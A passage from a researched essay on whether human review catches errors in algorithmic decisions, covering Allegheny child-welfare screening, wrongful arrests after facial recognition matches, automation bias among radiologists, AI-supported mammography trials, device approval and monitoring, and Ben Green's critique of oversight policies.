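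Later research on the same tool supports the idea that workers used information the model lacked. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The effect on accuracy was less clear. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that workers relied on their knowledge of a family's circumstances, but also felt pressure from the organisation about how often they disagreed with the tool. Some thought the tool predicted the wrong thing, because it forecast events up to two years ahead while they had to judge whether a child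 was safe now.

A judge with a risk score has the same advantage only if the judge also gets the underlying records and enough time to read them. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rarely had enough time.

### Facial recognition and the skipped checks

Police policies often say that a facial recognition match is only a lead. The ACLU of Minnesota quotes Detroit's policy of September 2019, which requires further investigation before officers connect anyone to a crime. It also quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Four months after Detroit adopted its policy, its police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches he had not stolen. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested* describes the match report in his case, which said in bold capitals that it was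 not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest.

Detectives in many other places ignored similar rules. For The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), reporters examined detailed records from 23 American police departments. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, count 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after such matches. In most of these cases, an ordinary check would have cleared the suspect:

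| Person arrested | What police overlooked or did not wait for |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints that pointed to somebody else |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | His arms, unlike the suspect's, had full tattoo sleeves |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma, not Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect and seventy pounds heavier |
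| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee during a fraud in North Dakota |

Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that Lipps stayed in jail until Christmas Eve and lost her house and car. None of the checks in the table required access to the software, and the detectives usually had time to make them. Police in St. Louis, for example, arrested Christopher Gatlin eight months after the assault they suspected him of.

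Gatlin's case also shows how a second check can merely repeat the first. Detectives put his photograph in a line-up for the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered little. He first favoured another man, but chose Gatlin after an officer prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. Even a fair line-up is weak evidence here, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. A witness who picks one of them confirms only the resemblance. According to Yu and Wessler, such line-ups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

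A correct match can also mislead. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau on suspicion of cashing a fraudulent cheque. He was the man in the video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque at the same bank on the same day, as the time stamp would have shown.

The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but The Washington Post found no independent test of it as police use it, with blurry images and an officer choosing a match from a list. Most departments don't keep records of their searches, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

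Judges sometimes fail to catch these errors too, because police request arrest warrants without mentioning the software. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had arrested him. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case continues.

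Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams goes further than a warning by barring officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. This rule is easier to enforce than an instruction to treat a match with caution, because a supervisor can see whether the file contains any other evidence.

### Mammograms and wrong suggestions

A wrong suggestion from an AI system can mislead radiologists, even though they are experts and can examine the same image as the system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked, using the standard categories. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

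| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, inexperienced readers would rate about 62 percent of the 40 mammograms correctly, less than the 70 percent they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. Very experienced readers would reach about 71 percent, barely better than accepting every suggestion.

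*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The results also do not show how well the radiologists would have read the 12 mammograms unaided. But a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

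### Screening that works better with AI

Radiologists working with AI have done well in real screening programmes. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists worked without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

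A German study of about 462,000 women gives more detail about how radiologists and software corrected each other. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again after they had judged an image unsuspicious, if the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted about half, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also questioned 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them.

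Radiologists with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back. The comparison is weaker than the Swedish one because radiologists chose when to use the system, and some of the researchers worked for its maker. But the order of work is worth copying. The radiologist forms a view first, and the software issues an alert only when its result differs strongly from the radiologist's. A court could use the same order for a summary. The judge would take notes first, and the tool would then list arguments from the file that the notes leave out.

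Even in medicine, human reviewers sometimes reject correct AI warnings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of past British mammograms in which a Google system replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers then settled the disputed cases. They cancelled unnecessary recalls for roughly 3,900 women without cancer, but also overruled the AI in 93 cases where a woman had cancer or later developed it. Eighty of these cancers were found only after the original screening. The reviewers often had reason to doubt the AI, which had not marked the right place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check.

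The researchers could count these mistakes because they had more than three years of follow-up for every woman. A court cannot count mistakes this way for people it keeps in custody.

### What approval and monitoring add

Radiologists, like judges, cannot inspect the neural network behind a suggestion. One difference is that other people examine medical products before radiologists use them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers must report harmful incidents. They also need permission for significant changes, unless the changes follow a plan the FDA has already approved. This gives hospitals some protection against a vendor replacing the model without telling them. No comparable federal agency approves risk scores for courts.

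However, approval is limited evidence that an AI device works, because most reach the market as "substantially equivalent" to an existing product, which does not require a new trial on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation had almost three times the odds of a recall. The problem in those cases was inadequate testing, rather than clinicians' lack of access to the code.

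American law also exempts some software for clinicians from this regulation. One criterion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, so human review can replace official approval only if the reviewer has access to that basis. Wisconsin's rule on COMPAS does not require that judges be able to review the basis for its scores.

Monitoring can catch problems that approval and earlier tests miss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system at 12 London sites without letting its results affect anyone's care. The system had performed well on images from 2015 and 2016. On images from 2023, it would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3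 percent. After about two weeks, the team raised the system's threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

The team noticed the problem by counting recalls, which requires no understanding of the network. A court could similarly run a new risk score for a month before showing it to judges, and compare the share of "high risk" results with what the vendor had promised. That would reveal a badly set threshold, but not whether individual predictions were right, which a hospital soon learns more about from biopsies.

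### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some emphasise officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools seem safe.

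According to Green, oversight policies let agencies promote an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for its flaws. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen the software. The people who had chosen it could point to the rule that officers must check its results.

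Green applies the same reasoning to *Loomis*. If Wisconsin's court would not have allowed COMPAS without a judge's review, it needed evidence that the review would fix what was wrong with the score. It had little such evidence. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after approval.

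One reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch errors. He acknowledges the Allegheny study, and the large screening studies appeared after his article. He also accepts that better design may improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. The Allegheny and screening studies weaken the claim that people can't oversee these systems, but not Green's demand for evidence, since the screening programmes are persuasive because researchers measured the results.

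Defenders of review can also point to Michigan, where findings made without any human involvement were wrong about twice as often as those with some. Green objects to accepting an otherwise unacceptable tool because a person reviews its output, but he does not want to remove the reviewer. Keeping authority with an accountable person is a good reason to have a judge decide, but it does not justify giving the judge a bad score.

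A more difficult objection is that Green's remedy, institutional approval, can also become a formality, as happened with the medical devices that reached the market without clinical validation. An agency that wants a tool will write a favourable justification, and few members of the public will read it. Approval would need an outside test and published error rates to be a much better safeguard than a promise of human review.

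His criticism applies more strongly to risk scores than to citations, which judges can look up.

### The five conditions compared

The ratings below describe typical use in the cases above, not what the rules require. Courts have two rows because checking a citation and checking a prediction are very different tasks. Feedback on citations comes mainly from the losing party, after the ruling.

| Use | Independent information | Prompt feedback | Time | Power to override | Prior testing |
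|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Robodebt and automatic MiDAS findings | No | No | No reviewer | No reviewer | Inadequate |
| Allegheny hotline | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, with approval for top scores | Partly |
| Police facial recognition | Available but often unused | No | Usually | Yes | Partly |
| AI in breast screening studies | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
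| Courts: citations and quotations | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Courts: risk scores | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Varies by tool and place |
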